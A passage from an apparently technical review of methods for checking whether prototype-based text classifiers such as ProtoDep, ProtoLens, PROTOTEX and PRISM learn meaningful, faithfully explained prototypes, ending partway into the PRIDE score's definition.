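The check is still useful because GPT-4 and the psychologists are different sources, and their agreement is worth knowing. A good match after training was also not guaranteed, since the prototypes could have moved far from their starting positions. ProtoDep's optimiser, AdamW, changes each number by roughly its learning rate, 0.001, at every update. With 2,524 training users in batches of 64, one pass through the data takes 40 updates. A number that moved in the same direction each time would change by about 0.04, which is more than the typical size of a number in a unit-length vector of 768 entries, 0.036.

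Comparing the matrix before and after training would settle much of this, provided the researchers also measured how far the prototypes had moved. Suppose the fatigue prototype scores 0.68 with its own list before training. If it still scores 0.68 afterwards and has hardly moved, the check shows only that GPT-4 wrote suitable sentences. If it still scores 0.68 but has moved far towards real tweets, it has adapted to how people write while keeping its meaning, which is ProtoDep's aim. A rise to 0.75 would be better still, because the standard version never uses the lexicon in training. A fall to 0.50 would indicate drift, even if 0.50 looked respectable in the final matrix alone.

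The two mood symptoms already resembled the others in GPT-4's sentences, and they still did after training. If Mahdavinejad and colleagues are right that the earlier resemblance caused the later one, the final matrix preserves at least some of the initial matrix.

Another useful comparison would be the lexicon matrix for ProtoDep-Acc, the variant with poor PRIDE scores, which could show whether the check can detect bad prototypes. If that matrix also had a high diagonal, a high diagonal would be poor evidence that the standard version's prototypes are good.

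These comparisons would still use the same encoder for the prototypes and the lexicon. Mahdavinejad and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoDep cannot learn meaningful prototypes if its encoder does not separate the initial symptoms. An encoder that does not separate restlessness from anxiety in the prototypes would not separate them in the lexicon's word lists either. The comparison is even more circular when the prototypes are initialized from the lexicon instead of from GPT-4's sentences. Researchers could at least initialize the prototypes from half of the lexicon's entries and keep the other half for the check.

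### How much similarity is there to begin with?

Whether a similarity of 0.58 is high depends on how similar unrelated texts are in the same space. Everything in this comparison concerns depression, so even terms for different symptoms will be fairly similar. Averaging entries raises the similarity further because it cancels out what is specific to each entry and keeps what they share.

Averaging entries raises the cosine similarity between lists, even when the lists describe different symptoms. If two entries typically have a cosine of 0.30 when they describe the same symptom and 0.20 when they describe different ones, then averages of 100 entries each have cosines of about 0.98 and 0.65. A cosine of 0.65 between the fatigue prototype and the appetite list would therefore look like a strong match, although the individual entries typically have a cosine of only 0.20. The cosine between averages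 also rises with list length, so a shuffled lexicon needs lists of the original lengths.

Han, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MD-ProTector*, deal with a similar problem in a classifier that distinguishes human writing from text generated by language models. All the embeddings of one class share a direction, which the researchers estimate by averaging them and scaling the result to length 1. They call this vector the class hub, $h$. Part of the training then works with what is left of each embedding $v$ when its component along the hub is removed:

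$$v^{\perp}=v-(v\cdot h)\,h$$

The same subtraction would help with a lexicon. Suppose the fatigue prototype and the three lists in the invented matrix all have length 1 and a component of 0.7 along a general "distress" direction. That direction contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to every cosine. Removing it lowers the fatigue prototype's similarities from 0.60, 0.58 and 0.45 to about 0.22, 0.18 and −0.08. The diagonal value is no longer high, but the sleep terms still rank first because the shared component is the same for every list in this example.

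Ranks are probably more reliable than the raw values for this reason. When Han, Hong and colleagues subtracted the hub from their trained detector's embeddings, the closest prototype within a text's own class stayed the same for 98.9% of machine-written and 98.3% of human-written test texts. ProtoDep's ranks might be less stable because its training does not use this subtraction. A list with an unusually large share of general distress terms could come first in every row. Subtracting each column's average before ranking would correct for that.

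### What a word list leaves out

A lexicon contains words and short phrases, while ProtoDep's prototypes started from sentences and moved towards tweets. A single word's meaning can depend on its context. Yazdavar and colleagues contrast a tweet about cutting a finger on a can of fruit with one about scars that don't heal "when you keep cutting". Their system counted "cut" as a sign of depression only where the surrounding text was negative. The lexicon check can't do this, because the encoder receives each entry without a surrounding tweet. The embedding of "cut" may therefore reflect cooking and haircuts as much as self-harm. Conversely, "sleep forever" contains a sleep word but may express suicidal thoughts.

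Comparing prototypes with full sentences would reduce this mismatch. In *Archetypes and Entropy*, Varadarajan, Lahnala and colleagues (2024) used prototypical statements based on theories of suicide risk to find relevant passages in people's writing. Such statements take more work to write than a word list, and a list of 180 terms can cover more ways of expressing a symptom than a handful of sentences. A simpler compromise is to put each term in a short sentence, such as "I feel exhausted", before embedding it.

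Negation is harder to check. Sentence encoders often place "I can't sleep" and "I can sleep again" fairly close together because they share a topic and most of their words. A prototype that responded to any mention of sleep would match the sleep list very well, but it would also raise the symptom score of someone whose insomnia had ended. A second list of opposites, such as "slept well" and "full of energy", would test for this. The sleep prototype should be clearly closer to the complaints than to the opposites.

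Slang also changes, and it differs between groups. The 2017 lexicon includes terms from Urban Dictionary, and the topic model built on it picked up further abbreviations, such as "ugw" for "ultimate goal weight" and "idec" for "I don't even care". *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents* reports that a lexicon written for adolescents identified suicide-related text better than lexicons not designed for them, in a test on 171,468 labelled entries. The same researchers then read all 8,247 entries that the lexicon had flagged in one group, partly to separate real suicidal thoughts from jokes and exaggeration. A prototype can match suicide-related vocabulary even when the texts behind it are mostly teenagers' complaints about homework, and comparing it with a lexicon would not reveal this.

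Losada and Gamallo (2018) argue that a group of experts cannot identify in advance all the ways people express depression, so an expert lexicon will always miss some. In *Evaluating Lexicon Incorporation for Depression Symptom Estimation* (2024), researchers marked the terms from Yazdavar and colleagues' lexicon in transcribed interviews. In the training set, these terms made up 0.6% of the words of people whose questionnaire scores indicated depression and 0.4% of other people's words. The difference was statistically significant, so the terms carry some information about depression, but almost all of the first group's words were outside the lexicon.

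Embeddings partly make up for gaps in the lexicon. "My head is such a mess right now" contains none of the lexicon's terms for poor concentration, yet an annotator put it under that symptom, and a good encoder might place it near terms such as "overthinking". The gaps can still make similarity scores unfairly low. If the concentration prototype moves towards tweets like this one, it comes to represent how people describe the symptom, but its similarity to the lexicon may fall. When a score is low, the tweets near the prototype should therefore be checked before concluding that training has ruined it.

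Some classes have no suitable lexicon. ProtoDep's non-depressed users share only the fact that they never tweeted a particular string of letters, so no expert could compile their typical vocabulary. Checking that the prototypes for these users are far from all nine symptom lists would not show whether the prototypes represent cheerful people, football fans or tweets from December 2016.

### Counting cues in the assigned texts

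MD-ProTector's prototypes have the same difficulty, since "written by a human" is not a topic with its own vocabulary. Each class has eight prototypes, which start as the centres of clusters in the training data and have no names. To describe them, Han, Hong and colleagues assign each of 7,200 test texts to the closest prototype of its true class and measure 21 features of the texts in each group, including sentence length, quotation, first-person words and a fixed list of review vocabulary, such as "staff", "delicious" and "hotel". They fixed the definitions before calculating any results for individual prototypes, so they could not adjust a word list to make a group look more coherent.

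One machine prototype, M5, has 386 texts. Of these, 62.7% come from the Yelp portion of the dataset, which consists of reviews, and 58.8% contain review vocabulary. Calling M5 the review prototype might only repeat where its texts came from, because any group of mostly Yelp texts will contain many words about food and staff, whatever else the texts have in common.

To separate the effect of the prototype from that of the source, Han, Hong and colleagues compared texts within the same source. Among the Yelp texts, for example, they checked whether those assigned to M5 contained more review vocabulary than other machine-written ones. They then averaged such differences over all sources with enough texts. The results supported M5's description. Texts assigned to another machine prototype, M1, used quotation 44.62 percentage points more often than other machine texts from the same sources. First-person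 words appear in 83.7% of the texts assigned to the human prototype H7, but the difference from other human texts from the same sources was −0.62 points and not significant. The researchers accept that H7's description reflects its mix of sources.

They also tested whether the descriptions depended on which texts were in the sample. They split the texts in half 50 times, described each prototype separately from each half using all 21 features, and compared the two descriptions. The mean cosine was 0.837 for machine prototypes and 0.908 for human ones, so the descriptions were fairly stable. But H7 would still match first-person texts in both halves, so stability does not show whether a description reflects the prototype itself or its sources. All the splits also used the same trained model, and a new training run could produce different prototypes.

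Han, Hong and colleagues ran a test close to the before-and-after comparison that ProtoDep lacks. They predicted the 21 features from each text's source, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added the prototype to which the text belonged. For machine texts, adding the prototype reduced the error by 20.16%. Clusters of frozen embeddings reduced it by between 11.74% and 13.49%, and a model trained without the loss that gives each prototype a separate role reduced it by only 0.58%. The prototypes had evidently captured differences in writing that the sources and simple clustering did not account for. For human texts, the reduction was smaller, at 5.90%.

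Counting lexicon terms is less circular than measuring cosine similarity, because the encoder still assigns texts to prototypes but doesn't affect whether a text contains the word "staff". For ProtoDep, researchers could count the lexicon terms in the tweets assigned to each symptom. If tweets assigned to fatigue contained sleep terms more often than fatigue terms, the label would be in doubt, whatever the cosine was. If 0.6% of the words were lexicon terms, as in the interviews, and they occurred independently, only about 9% of 15-word tweets would contain one. But the training set is large enough that tens of thousands of tweets could still be usable. The count would miss paraphrases and treat "not tired" as a mention of fatigue, so it works best alongside the embedding comparison.

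### Lexicons drafted by language models

Building a lexicon by hand is slow, so most prototype classifiers have no expert list to compare with. *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* (2025) describes a quicker method. GPT-4 Turbo drafted terms for 49 known risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and clinical experts validated the result, called the Suicide Risk Lexicon. Counts of its terms predicted risk from crisis counselling conversations better than LIWC, a widely used general lexicon for psychology, and about as well as some deep learning models.

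The Suicide Risk Lexicon could make the check more precise because it separates passive suicidal thoughts from active ones and from planning, whereas PHQ-9 has a single item for suicidal thoughts. In the counselling conversations, active thoughts and direct self-injury were stronger signs of imminent risk than passive thoughts. A prototype for "suicidal thoughts" that matched only the passive terms would score well against a single combined list but miss the people in most danger.

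Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, call this kind of coverage content validity, the extent to which a test captures the full range of expressions of what it measures. They argue that researchers usually check text models only against human labels and neglect such properties. In ProtoDep, content validity would require the seven sleep prototypes together to cover both insomnia and oversleeping. But the averaged prototype could match the sleep list as a whole even if all seven stood for insomnia.

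However, a lexicon drafted by a language model would make the circularity worse for a classifier like ProtoDep. If GPT-4 writes both the starting sentences and the word lists, high scores on the diagonal may show only that GPT-4 is consistent. Expert review helps, but experts can strike out a wrong term more easily than they can notice a missing one, so terms GPT-4 omitted could stay missing. If clinicians wrote a sample of terms before seeing the draft, their terms would show how much it omits and could also serve as a separate test of the prototypes.

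## Comparing prototypes with the nearest real texts

Looking at the real texts closest to a prototype can reveal unexpected patterns that a lexicon would miss, because a lexicon contains only vocabulary chosen in advance. Researchers use these texts in two ways.

The simpler procedure leaves the prototype as it is. A program embeds every training text, finds the one whose embedding lies closest to the prototype $p$, and displays it as a description of the prototype:

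$$x^*=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-p\|$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $x$ ranges over the training texts. Das and colleagues explain PROTOTEX's prototypes by showing the training texts nearest to them. The classifier still compares new texts with $p$, so the displayed texts don't affect its decisions.

The other procedure, projection, replaces $p$ with $f(x^*)$, as ProSeNet does every four training rounds. The classifier then compares new texts with the embedding of the displayed text.

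Both procedures depend on the gap $g$ between the prototype and its nearest text. For any new text with embedding $e$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\ \|e-f(x^*)\|-\|e-p\|\ \big|\le g$$

A small $g$ means that the displayed text and the prototype are about equally far from any other text, so the displayed text represents the prototype well and projection changes little. When $g$ is large, the displayed text may describe the prototype badly, and projection may change the classifier's decisions.

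### When the nearest text is far away

Every prototype has a nearest real text, even if that text is far away. Suppose a classifier has two prototypes that count towards "negative", and two randomly chosen reviews are typically about 4 apart.

| Prototype | Nearest training reviews | Distance | Label of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "We waited fifty minutes for a pizza." | 0.2 | Negative |
| A | "Nobody took our order for half an hour." | 0.3 | Negative |
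| A | "Very slow kitchen." | 0.3 | Negative |
| B | "The waiter forgot our drinks." | 3.0 | Negative |
| B | "Free parking after six." | 3.1 | Positive |
| B | "My sister loved the cake." | 3.2 | Positive |

Prototype B is hardly closer to its nearest review than two random reviews are to each other. Its next two neighbours have nothing to do with waiters, and both are positive although B counts towards "negative". If only the nearest review is shown, these problems are hidden. Prototype A then seems to be about waiting and B about forgetful waiters, and both explanations look equally good.

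Even when a prototype is very close to a real text, its other neighbours and their labels are useful. The ProSeNet prototype that seemed to stand for slow delivery coincided with a real review, and only its other neighbours showed that it responded to a turn from praise to complaint. Labels can also show that similar texts express different opinions. A prototype's neighbours might all mention a long wait, for example, while half are positive reviews that call the food worth it.

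Projecting B onto its nearest review would make its explanation exact, but it would also change B. If B is at (0, 0) and its three neighbours are at (3, 0), (0, 3.1) and (−3.2, 0), moving B onto the first review increases its distance from the parking review from 3.1 to 4.3, and from the cake review from 3.2 to 6.2. The classifier would no longer be using the prototype it learned, so its accuracy would need to be measured again.

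Encoders differ in scale, so a prototype's distance from its nearest real text has to be compared with a baseline, such as the usual distance between a training text and its own nearest neighbour. ProtoDep's prototypes probably start out farther than that from any real tweet. Each one includes random noise, so even a tweet whose embedding matched the base prototype exactly would be about 0.69 (0.025 × √768) away. The final distances would show how far training closed this gap. The same caution applies to the single tweets that serve as reference prototypes in ProtoDep's PRIDE scores.

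### Matching part of a text

A whole review can resemble a prototype in several ways, and readers who see the two side by side can't tell which similarity affected the classification. The classifier in *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) compares each prototype with a short stretch of the text, called a span. In the paper's example, "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable", one prototype could match the praise and another the complaint.

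ProtoLens cuts a text into short runs of words (runs of five worked best) and computes the cosine similarity between each run and the prototype. A small neural network turns the resulting series of similarities into several candidate regions, each with a centre $\mu$, a width $\sigma$ and a weight. ProtoLens selects the region with the largest weight as the span, which extends from $\mu-\sigma$ to $\mu+\sigma$, so a centre of 30 and a width of 4 would select runs 26 to 34. It then embeds the span, measures its similarity to the prototype and passes the similarities for all the prototypes to a logistic regression, which computes their weighted sum.

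The network is supposed to fit a mixture of bell curves to the similarities. However, the published equations use $\mu$ both for the centre of a curve over similarity values, which cannot exceed 1, and for a position in the text, which can be any number up to the text's length. This makes it unclear why a good fit should identify the best-matching words, although most of the spans in the paper's examples are sensible.

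To keep the prototypes meaningful, ProtoLens repeatedly moves them towards real sentences during training. It first sorts all the training sentences into clusters and keeps the 50 closest to each cluster's centre as candidates. For each prototype $p$, it finds the three most similar candidates and averages their embeddings to get a target $c$, at a distance $d$ from $p$. The new prototype is

$$p'=\omega\,(p+\tau u)+(1-\omega)\,c,\qquad \omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(d-\tau)}}$$

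where $u$ is the direction from $p$ to $c$, $\tau$ is the step length and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the rule switches between its two cases. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is large. A prototype 1.0 away from its target moves 0.2 towards it, and one that is only 0.05 away lands almost exactly on it.

Averaging three sentences' embeddings changes a prototype less than projection does, but the average may not be close to any of them. If the embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with one another, they are 1.0 apart and each is about 0.58 from the average. Wei and Zhu sensibly show all three sentences for each prototype, but don't report the distances.

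The lists in an earlier preprint, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024), show that reading several of a prototype's neighbours can reveal problems that accuracy figures would not. One prototype in the hotel-review classifier counts strongly towards "positive", with a weight of 0.808. Its nearest sentences include "I'm thrilled you had a wonderful stay" and "I am glad that you enjoyed your stay at the hotel." These read like replies from hotel managers, so the prototype may partly represent management replies that ended up in the data. The sentences for all ten prototypes listed under Amazon are about eating out, with hostesses, booths and slow waiters, so either the list belongs to another dataset or restaurant reviews got into this one.

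The preprint also has an example in which readers might give a weak match too much weight if they couldn't see its similarity score. For a favourable review of a film about Patrice Lumumba, ProtoLens matched the words "is a story of injustice, struggle" to a prototype whose sentences praise a visually stunning, absorbing story. The explanation lists this among the top three matches, but its similarity is only 0.319, compared with 0.732 and 0.720 for the other two.

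### Does a fall in accuracy show that meaning was lost?

Wei and Zhu tested the alignment step by training ProtoLens without it. They also trained a version without the diversity loss, which pushes prototypes apart.

| Dataset | Accuracy of full ProtoLens | Fall without alignment | Fall without diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.962 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| IMDB | 0.903 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Hotel | 0.963 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
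| Amazon | 0.937 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Steam | 0.931 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

Alignment evidently helps prediction. Without it, accuracy on the Yelp test set drops from 0.962 to 0.943, which means about 570 more mistakes across 30,000 reviews. The researchers go further and treat the drop as support for their claim that alignment keeps the prototypes semantically meaningful.

Alignment moves prototypes into regions where many sentences lie, which could improve accuracy whether or not a person can name what those sentences have in common. The accuracy gain from alignment therefore doesn't show that interpretable prototypes make a classifier more accurate. Removing the diversity loss, which doesn't involve real sentences, reduced accuracy more on every dataset. Even without alignment, ProtoLens was more accurate on Yelp than ProSeNet (0.932), whose prototypes coincide with real reviews.

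*Prototype Language Models* introduces PRISM, a language model whose prediction error barely depends on whether its prototypes resemble real text. PRISM generates text using prototypes, and its training includes losses that keep them close to real contexts. The researchers trained versions with and without these losses on simple stories. With the losses at their standard strength, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest real context was 0.987, compared with 0.179 without them. The prediction error was 1.2513 with the losses and slightly lower, at 1.2435, without them.

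A more direct test of alignment would compare the real sentences nearest to the prototypes in ProtoLens with and without alignment. If alignment preserves meaning, the aligned prototypes should be closer to real sentences, and people should find it easier to say what those sentences share.

### Two faults in the explanations

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* that three well-known prototype classifiers for text give unfaithful explanations. The classifiers are PROTOTEX, proto-lm and ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical notes. Three of the four researchers had built proto-lm.

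The first fault is that the displayed text has a different embedding from the prototype. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured this gap for each prototype in proto-lm and PROTOTEX, using one dataset of film reviews and one of cancer research abstracts, and found that it was never zero. They conclude that an explanation citing the displayed text is unfaithful, because that text's embedding isn't used in the calculation. They add that earlier tests of proto-lm's faithfulness removed prototypes to see what changed, but never involved the displayed texts.

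The researchers are right that the nearest real text plays no part in the decision, but a gap above zero is weak evidence of serious harm. A learned vector with hundreds of continuous values will almost never exactly match one of a limited number of texts. The triangle inequality shows that a tiny gap hardly matters, so the gaps need to be compared with the distances between texts. The researchers regard ProtoPatient as more faithful than the other two because its gaps are smaller. They suggest the gaps are smaller because its prototypes start as averages of real examples and no separate loss pulls them together or pushes them apart.

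The second fault concerns the choice of which prototype to cite. The explanations in proto-lm and PROTOTEX cite the closest prototypes without considering the class weights, which can reverse the order, as in the noodle example. Negative weights, which both classifiers allow, complicate matters further. Suppose another invented classifier labels a review negative on the basis of three prototypes:

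| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Weight for "positive" | Contribution to "negative" | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long wait | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cold food | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bland menu | 0.50 | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

"Long wait" is the closest prototype, so an explanation based on similarity would cite it. "Cold food" adds the most to the negative score, but "bland menu" separates the two classes the most, because it adds 0.10 to one score and subtracts 1.00 from the other, a difference of 1.10. The difference is 0.90 for "cold food" and 0.40 for "long wait", so ranking the prototypes by effect reverses their ranking by similarity.

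In one real case, ProtoLens labelled a review of a disaster film as negative and listed three prototypes in its explanation. The prototype for poor special effects has the lowest similarity, 0.657, but its weight of −0.956 gives it the largest contribution, −0.628. The prototype for having to sit through a film has the highest similarity, 0.676, and contributes −0.547. ProtoLens rescales the similarities before weighting them, but multiplying them all by the same factor would not change the order of the contributions. Wei and Zhu report the similarities and weights, so readers can calculate the contributions.

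### Faithful Alignment and what it costs

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose a remedy called Faithful Alignment, with one part for each fault. To deal with the mismatched text, they project every prototype onto the nearest training text after training. To deal with the choice of prototypes, they cite those with the largest products of weight and similarity for the predicted class:

$$\text{contribution of } j = W_{\hat c j}\,M_j$$

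where $\hat c$ is the predicted class, $W_{\hat c j}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for that class and $M_j$ is its similarity to the input. They also remove negative weights so that a prototype can no longer help one class by lowering another's score. In the invented example, replacing −2.0 with 0 would reduce the difference between the two scores from 2.4 to 1.4, and the probability of "negative" from about 92% to 80%. The remedy therefore changes the classifier as well as the explanation.

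The researchers compared the accuracy of all three classifiers with and without Faithful Alignment, using up to five encoders and five tasks. With it, proto-lm and ProtoPatient gained less than one percentage point on average, while PROTOTEX lost about three. PROTOTEX had large losses on two tasks, judging whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), although the researchers describe the reductions as minor.

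| Encoder used in PROTOTEX | QNLI before (%) | QNLI after (%) | RTE before (%) | RTE after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.3 | 82.0 | 66.7 | 53.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.3 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| BART-large | 93.2 | 88.9 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| ELECTRA | 92.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7b | 93.6 | 93.5 | 81.0 | 81.3 |

RTE has two classes, so an accuracy of 53% is little better than chance. With ELECTRA or Llama-2-7b, the remedy barely reduced accuracy. Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that PROTOTEX loses accuracy because its prototypes aren't assigned to classes from the start. The text nearest to a prototype that supports one class may belong to another, and projection moves the prototype onto that text anyway. For proto-lm, they allowed projection only onto texts from the prototype's own class. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison combines both changes, so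 the losses could also come from removing the negative weights.

The remedy may also select the wrong prototypes for PROTOTEX. According to the paper, PROTOTEX's final layer takes plain distances as input, which are larger for texts further from a prototype. With no negative weights, a prototype then adds most to a score when the text is far from it. If the explanation uses the largest product of weight and distance, it could cite a text because it is unlike the input. Converting distances into similarities first, as ProSeNet does, would avoid this.

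A prototype can also contribute a lot to the scores without affecting which class wins. Suppose one responds to any mention of a restaurant, with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2.0 for both classes. It would come first in the explanation, but it adds 1.8 to both scores and so leaves the gap between them unchanged. This can't happen in proto-lm after the remedy, because each prototype has a weight for only one class. In PROTOTEX, ranking prototypes by the difference between their contributions to the two classes would be safer.

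Projection needs enough texts to choose from. When Koulogeorge and colleagues used many prototypes in proto-lm but projected them onto only a small part of the training data, accuracy generally fell considerably, probably because the prototypes had to share so few examples. With ample data, aligned classifiers trained on short film-review excerpts were more accurate than the unaligned versions on longer IMDb reviews and on tweets.

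Explanations are also limited to texts in the training data. With a classifier like ProtoDep, users would see a real person's tweets, possibly about suicide, whereas an average of several tweets has no single author.

Koulogeorge and colleagues did not score faithfulness before and after projection, because they think no existing measure suits explanations made of whole examples. They argue from the design instead. After projection, the classifier uses the cited text's embedding in its calculation, and the reported contribution is the actual number the classifier added. This shows which example the classifier used, but not what about the example made the input similar to it. The researchers acknowledge that this remains hidden in the encoder.

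### A different corpus can suggest a different concept

Even a faithful display of the nearest texts depends on which texts are available. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be. The study examined BERT, then a widely used encoder, which gives each sentence an embedding of 768 numbers. To test whether individual numbers, which they call neurons, stood for recognisable concepts, the researchers looked for the sentences with the highest value for a given neuron.

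The study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences described events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Looking at only one collection would have given a convincing but apparently wrong idea of what the neuron represented.

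The researchers then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. However, both also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

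Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for this. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten will often share a topic even if the direction has no meaning. And some people see patterns very readily. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per set, while another recorded 0.56. The researchers did find some directions along which the frequency of particular words changed steadily in all four collections. A direction can therefore have a stable meaning, but the top ten sentences from one collection are a poor way to find it.

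A prototype is a point in the encoder's embedding space, and an encoder that groups similar texts will give almost any well-populated point a coherent set of neighbours. Coherent neighbours therefore don't show that training found a useful concept. To check, researchers could collect the neighbours of random points among the embeddings, mix these sets with the prototypes' sets, and ask people to name what the texts in each set have in common. If people could name the random sets just as easily, their names for the prototypes' sets would be little evidence that training had found useful concepts.

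One could also look up the nearest neighbours of each ProtoDep prototype in several collections, such as tweets from another year and Reddit posts. The neighbours of a fatigue prototype should describe tiredness in every collection. If they were about exhausted students in one and flight delays in another, the label would fit only the first.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes another setting in which common interpretability methods can mislead. Work on prototypes has since addressed parts of the problem. Comparisons within each source in MD-ProTector, for example, showed that one prototype's apparent preference for first-person writing reflected where its texts came from. Koulogeorge and colleagues found, in tests on IMDb reviews and tweets, that prototypes taken from one collection can support accurate decisions in another. They measured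 only accuracy, though, so the prototypes could still have had different kinds of neighbours in each collection.

### Adding the words a prototype makes more likely

PRISM offers a second source of evidence about each prototype. At every position in a text, it compares its current internal vector $z$ with all its prototypes and keeps the most similar ones. It then splits $z$ into a weighted sum of these prototypes and a remainder $r$. The matrix $W$ converts vectors into scores for every possible next word or word fragment, so the scores split in the same way:

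$$Wz=Wr+\sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the similarity between $z$ and prototype $p_i$. The product $Wp_i$ is a fixed list of scores, one for each vocabulary item. *Prototype Language Models* calls this list the prototype's signature. A reader can inspect the training contexts in which the prototype is most active and, separately, the words it makes more likely.

One prototype is highly active after the words "aims to build a sense of", and the top words in its signature include "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". Another is active in a passage about the Great Depression that ends "until America entered World War II in". Its signature begins with 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939 and 1940, which shows that it supplies years, although the passage alone might suggest a name like "economic history" or "the Second World War". The correct year, 1941, is only second on the list, so the prototype promotes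 wartime years in general, and other parts of the model must help choose among them.

The signature is an improvement on neighbours alone. It comes directly from the model's numbers, so it doesn't change when someone searches a different collection of texts. It can also expose a vague prototype. For a story about a dragon, the prototype that contributed most in a version of PRISM using 16 prototypes at a time had "story", "bird", "and" and "new" at the top of its signature. A version using 8 at a time relied on a prototype with "dragon", "knight" and "king".

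PRISM deliberately avoids projection. The rationale is that a training context is followed by one particular word but usually represents a range of possible continuations, so PRISM treats each prototype as the centre of a group of contexts. In the larger models, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest context was between about 0.94 and 1.00. The gaps are therefore small on average, but an average over thousands of prototypes could hide some that are far from any real context.

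The published examples probably make the prototypes look clearer than they usually are. The researchers chose them partly because the contexts and signatures visibly agreed. In a fairer test, people would read the contexts of randomly chosen prototypes and pick the matching signature from several.

Classifiers would gain less from this idea because they have few possible outputs. In a restaurant-review classifier, the equivalent of a signature is a pair of weights, one for "positive" and one for "negative". Prototypes for slow service and cold food could have identical weights, and only their neighbouring texts would distinguish them. ProtoDep has the same limitation. Its final layer chooses only between depressed and not depressed, so a sleep prototype and a fatigue prototype could push that choice in the same direction.

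## The PRIDE score: its definition, its origin in video recognition and its limits

ProtoDep's sleep and fatigue prototypes should lie in different places even if they push its decision in the same direction. Mahdavinejad and colleagues tested this with Prototype Similarity Difference (PRIDE), a score that is high when a prototype is close to the centre of its own category and far from the centres of the others. Ni, Liu and colleagues had defined PRIDE for video in *Multimodal Prototype-Enhanced Network for Few-Shot Action Recognition* (2024), which first appeared as a preprint in 2022. Mahdavinejad and colleagues applied it to text, using a single tweet as the centre of each symptom.

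### Recognising an action from five clips

In few-shot action recognition, a program has to recognise an action from only a few labelled clips. Ni and colleagues tested their programs in rounds called episodes. Each episode uses five actions absent from training, with five labelled clips of each. The program computes a prototype for each action from these clips and assigns a new clip to the action with the closest prototype. Unlike ProtoDep's prototypes, which stay fixed after training, these are computed anew in each episode.

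The researchers thought the wording of the labels could improve the prototypes. Someone who watches several clips of "lifting up one end of something" may take a while to see what the clips have in common, but knowing the label makes it obvious.

The video recognition method MORN builds on CLIP, a pair of encoders that give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. MORN takes eight frames from each clip and embeds them with CLIP's image encoder. An existing video classifier, either TRX or its descendant STRM, then combines the embeddings into a visual prototype $P^V$ for each action. TRX compares ordered pairs and triples of frames in the clip being classified with those in the labelled clips, so it builds a slightly different prototype for every new clip.

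For the text, MORN puts the label into a sentence template and embeds it with CLIP's text encoder. A small trainable network turns the result into a text prototype $P^T$. The final prototype is a weighted average of the two:

$$P^M=(1-\lambda)P^V+\lambda P^T$$

In the standard version, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which gives the clips and the label equal weight. The new clip that MORN compares with these prototypes has no label.

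MORN was usually more accurate than the classifiers it was built on, but the improvement could have come from a part of the system other than the prototypes. Ni and colleagues wanted evidence that the prototypes had improved, so they needed a way to score them.

### The centre of a category

Ni and colleagues score a prototype by comparing it with a reference they call the "real prototype". They based this reference on earlier work with images, *Prototype Completion with Primitive Knowledge for Few-Shot Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020). A prototype computed from one photograph of a meerkat may be misleading if the photograph doesn't show the animal's legs or tail. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to fill in such gaps, using the average embedding of all the images in a category as the target.

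They also used this average to judge the results. In 1,000 episodes with one labelled image per category, they measured the cosine similarity between the estimated prototypes and the averages. The table shows these similarities next to each version's accuracy.

| How the prototype was made | Cosine with the average of all images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From one image | 0.55 | 61.2% |
| Completed by the network | 0.71 | 65.6% |
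| Both combined, with help from unlabelled images | 0.90 | 73.1% |

Here closeness to the centre and accuracy rise together, but they don't always. An older method, SRestoreNet, reached a cosine of 0.79 and an accuracy of 61.1%, while another, BD-CSPN, had a lower cosine of 0.67 but a higher accuracy of 65.9%. The two accuracy figures come from different image encoders, which may explain the reversal. Such cases can also be expected more generally, because a prototype can be close to its own centre and just as close to another category's.

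### How to compute PRIDE

PRIDE takes the other categories into account by subtracting the prototype's average similarity to them. Ni and colleagues first compute a reference prototype for each category $i$ in the test data, by averaging all the prototypes of that category:

$$P_i^{\text{real}}=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{x\in C_i}P_i(x)$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of test clips in category $i$, and $P_i(x)$ is the prototype of that category built for clip $x$. They then take the cosine similarity between the prototype they want to score and every reference prototype:

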